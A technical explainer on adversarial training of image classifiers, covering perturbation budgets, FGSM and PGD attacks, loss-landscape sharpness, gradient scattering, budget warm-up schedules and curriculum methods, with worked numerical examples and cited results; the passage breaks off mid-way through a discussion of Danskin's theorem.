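# Adversarial training: its loss landscape, its decision boundary, and why it stalls or overfits

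## What adversarial training does, and how its loss and decision boundary are described

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until it labels a set of example images correctly. Adversarial training first alters each example, within a fixed limit, in the most damaging way an attack can find, and then trains the network on the altered copies. The method is more than ten years old, and Feng and Paudice still describe it as the de facto approach to training robust models in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026).

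Adversarial training can fail in two ways, one that seems like too little fitting and one that seems like too much. If the limit on changes to the images is large, training can get stuck near its starting point, with a network that gives every image the same label. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) trace this problem to the shape of the loss. Under a smaller limit, the network trains well, but its resistance to these changes eventually declines on new images while still improving on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Explaining either failure requires knowing exactly what the procedure minimises and how researchers measure the outcome.

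### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for a test image to which they had made an imperceptible, non-random change that altered a network's prediction. The definition needs a limit on the size of the change, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog can also alter the prediction. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change.

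The most common rule is the maximum norm (ℓ∞), which takes the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks receive it divided by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every value change at once, each by at most 8 of those units. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) takes the square root of the sum of squared changes. For an image with two pixel values, the allowed images form a square around the original under ℓ∞ and a disc under ℓ2.

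Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Rice and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm and 128/255 in the Euclidean norm. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 443/255, more than three times the Euclidean budget.

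*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered version of a correctly classified image that stays within the perturbation budget, is misclassified, and is still a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1.

### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let θ stand for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on that image. Usually it is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Over N training images, adversarial training aims at

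$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most for fixed weights. Training is the outer minimisation, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. If training brought the full objective close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could change the predicted label of any training image.

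That guarantee holds only for the exact maximum, which nobody can compute for a deep network because the loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget. In practice, the attack finds a perturbation with high loss, and researchers plot that loss as the robust loss. It can be lower than the true worst-case loss but not higher.

### One training iteration

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from the gradient of the loss in the input, a list with one number per pixel value that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the loss were a straight slope, the worst perturbation in the maximum norm would be obvious: push every value to the edge of its budget, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is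 negative. FGSM does exactly this, in one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues also use the linear approximation to explain why tiny changes to an image can change a model's prediction. If a linear score over n pixel values has weights of average magnitude m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by up to εmn. This maximum shift grows with the number of pixels, even when ε stays fixed.

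The loss of a deep network is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, so one long step can miss the points where the loss is highest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps instead. Rice and colleagues use ten steps of size α = 2/255 for a budget of 8/255, on batches of 128 images. An iteration with their settings runs as follows.

1. For each image, the attack draws a random starting perturbation within the budget.
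2. It computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image and moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. It projects the result back into the budget. In the maximum norm this means clipping: any change beyond ±ε returns to ±ε. A second clip keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss in the weights, at the perturbed images, and moves the weights a short way against it.

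Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, more than the 16/255 between opposite edges of the budget, so the attack can reach any corner from any starting point. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so with ten steps plus the weight update, an iteration takes roughly eleven times as much compute as in ordinary training. With FGSM, it takes about twice as much.

The weight update treats the perturbed images as fixed data. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent through FGSM cannot account for how the perturbations will change with the new weights. They trained on both clean and perturbed images, weighted equally in the loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbed images alone.

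In a two-pixel example, the classifier has a single score, s = 12x₁ − 6x₂ − 3, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values divided by 255. A positive score means class A, the correct class, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)). The clean pixel values are 130 and 120, and the random start shifts them by −7 and −3. At that point the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about (−5.9, +2.9). Its sign is (−1, +1), so the step lowers the first pixel by 2 and raises the second by 2. The first pixel is now 9 below its original value, 1 more than allowed.

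| Stage | Pixel values | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 130, 120 | 0.294 | 0.557 |
| Random start | 123, 117 | 0.035 | 0.676 |
| After the sign step | 121, 119 | −0.106 | 0.747 |
| After projection | 122, 119 | −0.059 | 0.723 |
| After five more steps | 122, 128 | −0.271 | 0.838 |

The score turns negative during this step, so the classifier now gives the wrong class. After five more steps, the second pixel reaches its own limit and the attack stays there. FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step from the clean input, because this classifier is a logistic regression model, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression.

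A weight update with a step size of 0.1 changes the coefficients from 12 and −6 to about 12.027 and −5.972 and the constant from −3 to −2.943. The loss at the perturbed input falls from 0.838 to 0.791. The new worst-case loss is also 0.791, because the worst corner of a linear model depends only on the signs of the coefficients, which have not changed. In a deep network, the loss at the old perturbed input is not guaranteed to be the new worst-case loss.

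### One loss, two surfaces

The example used two gradients of the same loss. The attack uses the gradient with respect to the inputs to increase the loss while the weights stay fixed. The optimiser then holds the perturbed inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, using the gradient with respect to the weights. Below, "loss landscape" means the loss as a function of the weights, unless the text names the input. Liu and colleagues distinguish the landscape of ordinary training from the adversarial one, in which the height at each setting of the weights is the average worst-case loss.

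The decision boundary is the set of points in input space where the predicted class changes. In the two-pixel example, it is the straight line 12x₁ − 6x₂ = 3. Each weight update moves that line, so as the weights follow a path through weight space, the boundary moves among the training points.

### Gradient, Hessian and sharpness

The gradient in the weights describes the slope of the loss landscape at a given point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights, describes how that slope changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the sharpness. A sharp point is like the floor of a narrow gorge, where a small sideways move in the weights raises the loss steeply.

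Sharpness matters for training because it limits the learning rate, or step size, η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a parabola of curvature a. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηa. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the iterate switches sides at each step but gets closer to the lowest point. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so each step lands further away. The steps diverge when the curvature exceeds 2/η. A neural network's loss resembles a parabola only near a given point, so the threshold is a local guide.

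Cohen and colleagues warn that other papers use the word "sharpness" for different quantities, many of them connected to performance on new data. Adversarial training adds a further complication, because the worst-case inputs depend on the weights and a full second derivative would have to account for how those inputs change. Feng and Paudice hold the adversarial examples fixed when they compute the Hessian, which they describe as standard practice, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. The result is the curvature for one fixed set of perturbed images, without any bends or kinks caused by changes in the worst-case images.

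### Margin and logit margin

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines two similarly named quantities that describe how safely a network classifies a point. A network gives each class an output score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The logit margin of a point is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the prediction is right and zero on the decision boundary. The margin is the distance in input space from a correctly classified point to that boundary, measured in a stated norm. A point is robust within a perturbation budget ε if its margin exceeds ε, because no perturbation within the budget can then change the predicted class.

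In the two-pixel example, if the other class has a fixed score of zero, the clean input has a logit margin of 0.294. Dividing this by the sum of the absolute coefficients, 18, gives a margin in the maximum norm of 0.0163, or about 4.2/255, which is well below a budget of 8/255. Multiplying all three numbers in the score by ten raises the logit margin to 2.94 and lowers the clean loss from 0.557 to 0.051. The boundary does not move, so the margin in the maximum norm is still about 4.2/255. The worst-case loss rises from 0.838 to 2.77 because the wrong prediction at the corner of the budget also becomes more confident.

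Within one network, an image with a larger logit margin can also lie closer to the decision boundary. To a first approximation, an image's distance from the boundary is its logit margin divided by how steeply that margin falls as the image moves towards the boundary. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 4 and a steepness of 200, and another has a logit margin of 1 and a steepness of 20. The first lies about 5/255 from the boundary and the second about 13/255. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can therefore flip only the first, even though its logit margin is larger.

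Many studies nevertheless use the logit margin, since it takes only one forward pass to compute, while nobody can compute the exact margin of a deep network in general. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two are related. The last layer of a network is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so if the weight vectors of all pairs of classes are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the boundary in that feature space. Whether it also ranks points correctly by their distance in input space depends on how the earlier layers stretch the input, and one has to check that for each network. To estimate the margin itself, both groups use an attack called FAB, which searches for a nearby point on the boundary. The distance to any such point is an upper bound on the true margin.

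### Learning-rate schedules and checkpoints

Training runs in epochs, each a full pass through the training images. A learning-rate schedule sets the step size for every epoch. Step decay is common in this field, and Rice and colleagues use a typical version, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The large early steps move the weights far, and the smaller later ones let them settle. For plain gradient descent, each tenfold cut also raises the sharpness threshold 2/η tenfold, from 20 to 200 to 2,000, so the weights can come to rest in much sharper regions.

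During training, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The best checkpoint has the highest robust accuracy, which is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under attack. The final checkpoint is the model at the end of training. Rice and colleagues average the final robust accuracy over the last five epochs to reduce noise. Because choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test images leaks information about the test set into the choice, they also set aside 1,000 training images as a validation set and use those to choose the checkpoint.

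### Why the attack has to be named

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, which may miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one that a stronger attack can lower. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Random restarts can also strengthen an attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) runs 20-step PGD from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image.

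Weak attacks can fail on a network that isn't robust because its gradients are uninformative, which is known as gradient masking. Rescaling the logits, as in the two-pixel example, is enough to cause it. If all logits are multiplied by a large constant, every decision and margin stays the same, but the probability of the predicted class comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then has no gradient sign to follow. On a CIFAR-10 network of this kind, Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 79.7% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 40.2% under their full set of attacks.

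That set, AutoAttack, consists of two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models. When Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The drop is smaller for well-behaved models, but still large enough to distort comparisons between papers that use different attacks. For a CIFAR-10 model from Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 58% to 53.4%.

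## Why a large perturbation budget makes training stall

At a large perturbation budget, a linear model can minimise its robust loss by giving every image the same label, in which case a better optimiser would not help. A deep network may have much better weights that training never reaches. Liu and colleagues begin with linear models, where they can prove what happens, and then measure how closely deep networks follow the same behaviour.

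### Linear models: when a constant classifier is the best one

In their linear model, each of K classes has a weight vector, and the logit of a class is the dot product of that vector with the image, with no constant term. Weights that classify an image correctly under every perturbation within a budget ε also do so for any smaller budget, so the set of such weights shrinks or stays the same as ε grows.

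If all the weights of a linear model are zero, every class gets the same logit and the loss is ln K for any image, where K is the number of classes. Along some directions in weight space, moving away from zero never lowers the robust loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the set of these directions grows with the perturbation budget ε and, beyond some budget, contains every direction, so the best linear model is then a constant classifier.

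The threshold in their proof depends on the weights and, with three or more classes, grows without limit as the weights shrink towards zero. A simpler argument gives a fixed threshold. If ε is at least the image's highest pixel value, the attack can turn the image black. Every pixel is then zero, so all the logits are zero whatever the weights are, and the worst-case loss is at least ln K. The collapse may begin at a smaller budget.

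Their one-parameter example shows the change. The input is x = 1, the only weight is θ, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(θx)), which training can lower by making θ negative. The attack can move the input anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and it uses the largest value when θ is positive and the smallest when θ is negative. At θ = 0, the slope of the loss in θ is half the attacked input.

| ε | Worst input for θ < 0 | Worst input for θ > 0 | Slope just left of 0 | Slope just right of 0 | Robust loss at θ = −2 |
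|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.127 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.913 |

The loss at θ = 0 is always ln 2, or about 0.693. With ε = 0.6, the slope is positive on both sides of θ = 0, so gradient descent moves θ to the left and the loss keeps falling. With ε = 1.2, the loss rises on both sides, so θ = 0 is the minimum. The behavior changes at ε = 1, where the attack becomes able to set the input to zero.

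### Gradient scattering

The example also has a kink. At θ = 0, the slope jumps by 0.6 for the smaller budget and by 1.2 for the larger one, because the worst-case input jumps from one end of the allowed range to the other. Liu and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in deep networks. They assume that the gradient in the weights changes smoothly, at a rate of at most L_θθ as the weights move and at most L_θx as the input moves. Let x₁ and x₂ be the worst-case inputs at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Going from one gradient to the other takes two moves. Changing the weights while keeping the input costs at most L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Swapping x₁ for x₂ costs at most 2εL_θx, since two points within the same budget are at most 2ε apart. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the robust loss at the two settings, then

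$$\|g_1-g_2\| \le 2\epsilon L_{\theta x} + L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

The term 2εL_θx stays the same however close the two weight settings are. The robust loss is continuous, but its gradient can change abruptly between neighbouring weights, and more so under a larger budget, an effect called gradient scattering. In the one-parameter example, L_θx is ½ at the kink, so the term equals ε, which is exactly the size of the jump in the gradient.

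The bound gives the worst case, and a given network may stay far below it. In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) call it loose and hard to compute, because both constants have to hold for all weights and all inputs. The smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU, the most common activation function, because it has a kink at zero. Liu and colleagues cover ReLU by adding constants to the bound. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper objected that the theory therefore doesn't explain scattering in ReLU networks. A separate analysis, *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021), also concludes that the smoothness of the robust loss depends on the constraint on the attack, and that the loss's gradient can have no finite rate of change at some points.

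### Gradients that do not vanish

On a smooth loss, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a batch of images, is guaranteed to shrink the gradient to zero over a long run if the step size is suitable. Liu and colleagues prove only a weaker result for the robust loss. After many steps, the probability that the gradient is longer than γεL_θx is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for any γ of at least 2. The last step of their proof contains an algebra error. Rearranging the previous line gives a bound of 4/(γ − 2)², which is informative only when γ exceeds 4. At γ = 6, the correct bound is 25% rather than 14%.

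With either formula, the cap on how often large gradients occur loosens as ε grows. The theorem doesn't prove that any large gradients persist, but the one-parameter example shows that they can. With ε = 1.2 and a step size of 0.1, a step from just right of zero moves θ about 0.11 to the left, and θ then takes about eleven steps of 0.01 to come back. The slope is always at least 0.1 in magnitude. A shrinking step size would still let θ settle at zero, so a large gradient late in training does not by itself mean that the weights are bad.

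*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that adversarial training can fail to converge in a special case, where a linear model is trained with the loss of a support vector machine on synthetic data with many weakly predictive features that an attack can reverse. The weight of such a feature cannot keep the same sign from one round of training to the next, so the weights could converge only to zero. Under a stated condition on the data, their length stays above a fixed positive value, so they never converge.

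### What happens in CIFAR-10 networks

Liu and colleagues tested whether deep networks follow this pattern by training ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 weight updates, networks trained with larger budgets had smaller gradients, their weights stayed closer to their starting point, and their robust error on training images fell more slowly. Common initialisation schemes start the weights near zero, and in the linear case the constant classifier's weights are zero.

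In the last 2,000 updates the order was reversed, with the gradient almost zero in ordinary training and larger at larger budgets. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights are still fluctuating at the end of training. But they measured each gradient on a single batch, and such gradients vary from batch to batch unless the network fits every image. Networks fit their training images less well under a large budget, so part of the late gradient may be sampling noise.

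They also estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the final networks, which increased with the budget. To check that this wasn't just because the loss was larger overall, they divided the eigenvalues by the average robust loss at random weights. That average was between 2.303 and 2.307 for all four budgets, close to ln 10, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of ten classes, so the division hardly changed the comparison.

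Some of this sharpness would appear even without jumps in the worst-case input. For logistic regression with weights of fixed length, Liu and colleagues prove that the curvature grows with ε in every direction, as long as the model still classifies all the perturbed images correctly. The logistic loss is nearly flat for confident correct predictions and most curved at the decision boundary, and the attack pushes images towards that boundary. If the attack lowers an image's score from 3 to 1, that image's contribution to the curvature rises more than fourfold, from 0.045 to 0.197.

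Large eigenvalues also appear too late to explain a stall at the start of training. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024), the top eigenvalues stay small throughout the first learning-rate phase and are very large in the last. The paper argues that the robust loss cannot become low without a few large eigenvalues.

The Hessian is computed with the perturbed images held fixed, so it cannot reveal jumps in them. Liu and colleagues tested for these jumps separately. They moved the final weights a short distance in opposite directions, attacked the training images at both points, and measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations of each image. Along a random direction, the perturbations were nearly the same and the robust error did not change, but along the direction of greatest curvature, the similarity was much lower and the robust error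 rose sharply. The worst-case inputs and the loss therefore change quickly along the same direction. The experiment doesn't establish which change causes the other, and because the moves were finite, it cannot distinguish a true jump from a fast but continuous change.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) offers independent support, finding that the weight gradient changes more abruptly between neighbouring weights in PGD training than in TRADES, a variant that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. At a budget of 64/255, PGD training failed to converge, while TRADES reached a training accuracy of about 50%. The paper attributes the failure to the unstable gradient.

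### Dead layers, small networks and separated minima

ReLU networks can also get stuck because their neurons die. A ReLU neuron is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training favours dead neurons, since no perturbation can change their output. If every neuron in one layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning, while the layers after it get the same input for every image. The network then gives the same output for every image, and gradient descent cannot fix this. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens when the network is narrow and the budget is large.

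Width mattered a lot in their experiments on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with a perturbation budget of 0.4 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The two narrowest versions failed to train when the budget was constant but did well when it rose gradually. Narrow networks can therefore represent a robust classifier that training at a constant budget fails to find. Size is not the only factor, since ResNet18 was more robust on CIFAR-10 than VGG, an older design with more weights.

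The good solutions also seem to lie further apart at larger budgets. For networks trained on clean images, a curved path of low loss through weight space can usually connect two that started from different points. Liu and colleagues trained such curves between pairs of robust networks and found that the loss rose along them at larger budgets. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports a barrier in the loss on adversarial examples along paths between models. These searches cover only simple curves, so a more complicated path of low loss may exist.

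### A failure of the optimiser

Training may stall because no robust classifier exists at that budget or because the optimiser has failed to find one. For MNIST, a robust classifier should exist at any budget below 0.5, because nearly all pixels are black or white and a threshold at half brightness undoes almost any smaller change. At 0.5 and above, the attack can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

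Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that training from random weights fails well below that limit. Above a budget of about 0.35, the robust loss did not fall even on the training images, and changing the architecture, the optimiser or the learning rate made little difference. They then took a network already trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. It reached 98% accuracy on clean images and 90% under a 200-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.4, compared with 15% under the same attack for the network trained only at 0.3. Weights that are robust at 0.4 therefore exist, and the optimiser can reach them from a better starting point.

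The same method worked less well on CIFAR-10. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 gave 32% robust accuracy at the larger budget, compared with 18% for the original network. Raising it to 32/255 gave 16% robust accuracy, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing, and clean accuracy fell to 33%. The task itself may be close to impossible at such budgets.

Shaeiri and colleagues also plotted the robust loss along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. When training started from random weights, the curve was convex for small ε but stopped being convex as ε grew. When it started from the weights of an already robust network, the curve was close to convex. They were also surprised that networks seemed trainable at budgets of 0.5 or more. No classifier can be robust at those budgets, so the attack must have missed the worst inputs.

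The budget at which training collapses depends on the set-up. Sitawarin and colleagues could not train their MNIST network at a budget of 0.35 or above with any combination of optimiser, learning rate and random seed. Yet Liu and colleagues used a low learning rate to train a LeNet at a constant budget of 0.4, and it reached a robust error of 8.6% under 50-step PGD.

### Budget warm-up and periodic scheduling

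If a good solution is reachable from the weights of a network trained at a smaller budget, the obvious remedy is to raise the budget during training. Liu and colleagues propose two schedules. With d the current epoch and D the length of the schedule,

$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=(\epsilon_{\max}-\epsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}+\epsilon_{\min},$$

$$\epsilon_{\cos}(d)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)(\epsilon_{\max}-\epsilon_{\min})+\epsilon_{\min}.$$

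The linear and cosine schedules both clip ε between zero and the target budget. On CIFAR-10, ε_min is 0 and ε_max is 16/255 for a target of 8/255, so both schedules reach the target halfway through training and then stay there. A quarter of the way through, the linear schedule is at 4/255 and the cosine schedule is at about 2.3/255.

On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did. They sped up training when the learning rate was low and prevented divergence when it was high. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have the same effect, and some runs with higher final rates failed to converge.

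Periodic adversarial scheduling adds restarts. Liu and colleagues divide 200 epochs into periods of 100, 50 and 50, and reset both the learning rate and the perturbation budget at the start of each. They save the network at the end of every period and combine the predictions of the three saved networks. Training takes no longer, but each prediction requires running all three. AutoPGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, used here with the cross-entropy loss. The results below are for ResNet18, in per cent.

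| Learning rate and model | Budget | Clean error | Robust error, PGD-10 | Robust error, AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resets, single network | Constant | 18.62 | 55.00 | 57.26 |
| No resets, single network | Cosine | 18.43 | 53.95 | 56.16 |
| No resets, single network | Linear | 18.55 | 53.46 | 55.69 |
| Periodic, three networks | Constant | 21.00 | 48.98 | 50.29 |
| Periodic, three networks | Cosine | 19.90 | 48.57 | 49.71 |
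| Periodic, three networks | Linear | 20.26 | 48.60 | 49.73 |

Warm-up alone lowers the robust error of a single network by about 1.5 points. Periodic learning rates and the ensemble lower it by 6 points with no change to the perturbation budget, and adding warm-up to them lowers it by only another 0.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from changing the budget. The comparison uses the single networks' final checkpoints, which robust overfitting may already have weakened, and doesn't include their best checkpoints.

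On VGG, warm-up without restarts left the PGD-10 error at about 56%, though the linear schedule cut clean error from 28.3% to 23.6%. Liu and colleagues write that their schedules are consistently better than a constant budget, but in one VGG comparison the cosine schedule had a slightly higher error than the constant budget, 58.9% against 58.7%. The clearest gain in robustness was on MNIST, where the budget was large enough to hinder training and the schedule cut the error under PGD from 8.6% to 6.6%.

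A NeurIPS reviewer made a similar complaint, calling the effect minimal on VGG and 1–2% elsewhere. The reviewer also thought the paper's claim that the strategy "can effectively overcome these challenges" was slightly overstated. Another reviewer criticised the unusual attack settings and the lack of attacks that work without gradients. Liu and colleagues added stronger tests to address both points, and that reviewer then recommended acceptance.

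### Curricula that adjust the attack

Budget warm-up is a form of curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. Shrinking the budget is only one way to make an attack easier. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) strengthens the attack in stages, for instance by adding PGD steps, and moves on when validation accuracy has not improved for ten epochs. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) controls how close the attack comes to a local maximum of the loss. The gain from weak early attacks shrank when the budget was only 2/255, which is consistent with large budgets making the start of training difficult. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) objects that both methods need hand-tuned rules for when to raise the difficulty. Its method stops the attack soon after the network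 misclassifies an image, so the attack automatically runs longer as the network becomes more robust.

Sitawarin and colleagues put these methods into one formula. The attack still maximises the loss within the budget, but a measure of difficulty, ψ, must stay below a limit λ that rises during training:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi(x+\delta)\le\lambda.$$

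The main method, P-SAT, defines ψ as the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the true class. With λ at 0, the attack stops once it crosses the decision boundary. With λ at 1, the constraint has no effect, which leaves ordinary adversarial training. A second version, H-SAT, uses the largest Hessian eigenvalue as ψ. It needs about 50% more computing time and did worse in most settings, partly because curvature is low for very hard images as well as easy ones.

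The following figures give clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. Imagenette is a ten-class selection of larger photographs.

| Dataset and budget | Standard adversarial training | P-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.45 | 11.2 / 11.2 | 97.9 / 58.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80.7 / 45.2 | 84.0 / 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 63.7 / 23.8 | 67.0 / 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 41.7 / 15.2 | 52.6 / 12.2 |
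| Imagenette, 16/255 | 49.1 / 28.0 | 72.2 / 31.3 |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | 42.6 / 21.1 | 62.2 / 20.0 |

On MNIST, standard training collapsed to a constant classifier, and the curriculum prevented this. On CIFAR-10, standard training did not collapse, and P-SAT raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy at all three budgets. Sitawarin and colleagues count this as progress because they add the two accuracies together, which they describe as one option among many. P-SAT also ended at weights with lower sharpness than standard training did, so a smoother loss landscape did not bring higher robust accuracy with this network on CIFAR-10.

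### Later schedules and fine-tuning

Later results for networks trained from scratch are similar. In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), using a budget of 4/255 until epoch 80 raised clean accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points and robust accuracy by less than half a point. Other methods adapt the budget during training. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) fixes a target for the loss on perturbed images and sets the budget to meet it, while *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) combines a rising overall limit with a separate strength for each image. Certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, also routinely increases the budget gradually. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) describes a warm-up in which the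 budget starts at zero and grows slowly at first to keep training stable.

The effect is much larger when training starts from a network pretrained on clean images. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six such networks on five image datasets. With a constant budget of 8/255, most runs failed. On the car dataset, the Swin network reached only 13.2% accuracy on clean images and 5.6% under a ten-step AutoPGD attack.

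Their schedule multiplies the target budget by a factor α that depends on the epoch t:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 out of 50 epochs, the same network reached 78.0% clean and 23.5% robust accuracy. At 8/255, the schedule improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations and robust accuracy in 28. At 4/255, the constant budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine combinations.

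The training curves resemble the early stall in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With a constant budget of 4/255, Swin's accuracy on the car dataset stayed below 5% until about epoch 25. For the first 20 epochs, its loss was almost the same on clean and perturbed images. A nearly constant classifier would produce this pattern, because its output barely depends on the image and so barely changes when the image is perturbed. Across runs, longer delays were associated with larger drops in final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

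How fast the budget rises also matters. Shaeiri and colleagues found that starting from a network trained on clean images did not help with large budgets. Ngnawé and colleagues found the same when they switched directly from zero to the full budget. Accuracy dropped back to its initial level and usually didn't recover. A linear rise over all 50 epochs worked almost as well as their full schedule.

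When the pretrained network is already robust, a constant budget no longer causes such failures, and the schedule can reduce robustness. For a robust vision transformer fine-tuned on images of aircraft at 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy only from 63.0% to 63.5% and lowered robust accuracy from 43.3% to 34.8%. The first 12 epochs of the schedule use no attack, which may undo some of the network's initial robustness.

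## Why a training step can fail to lower the worst-case loss

Each weight update treats the perturbed images as fixed, whatever the schedule for the perturbation budget. This did no harm in the two-pixel example because the worst corner stayed the same after the update. But in a deep network, a step that lowers the loss at one perturbed input can raise it at another input within the same budget.

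### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

The usual justification for the update is a theorem that Danskin published in 1966. Let f(θ) be the worst-case loss of one image at weights θ, and let S*(θ) be the set of perturbations that reach it. Assume that the loss and its gradient in the weights are continuous. As the weights start to move in a direction d, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

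$$D_d f(\theta)=\max_{\delta^*\in S^*(\theta)}\ \big\langle d,\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big\rangle .$$

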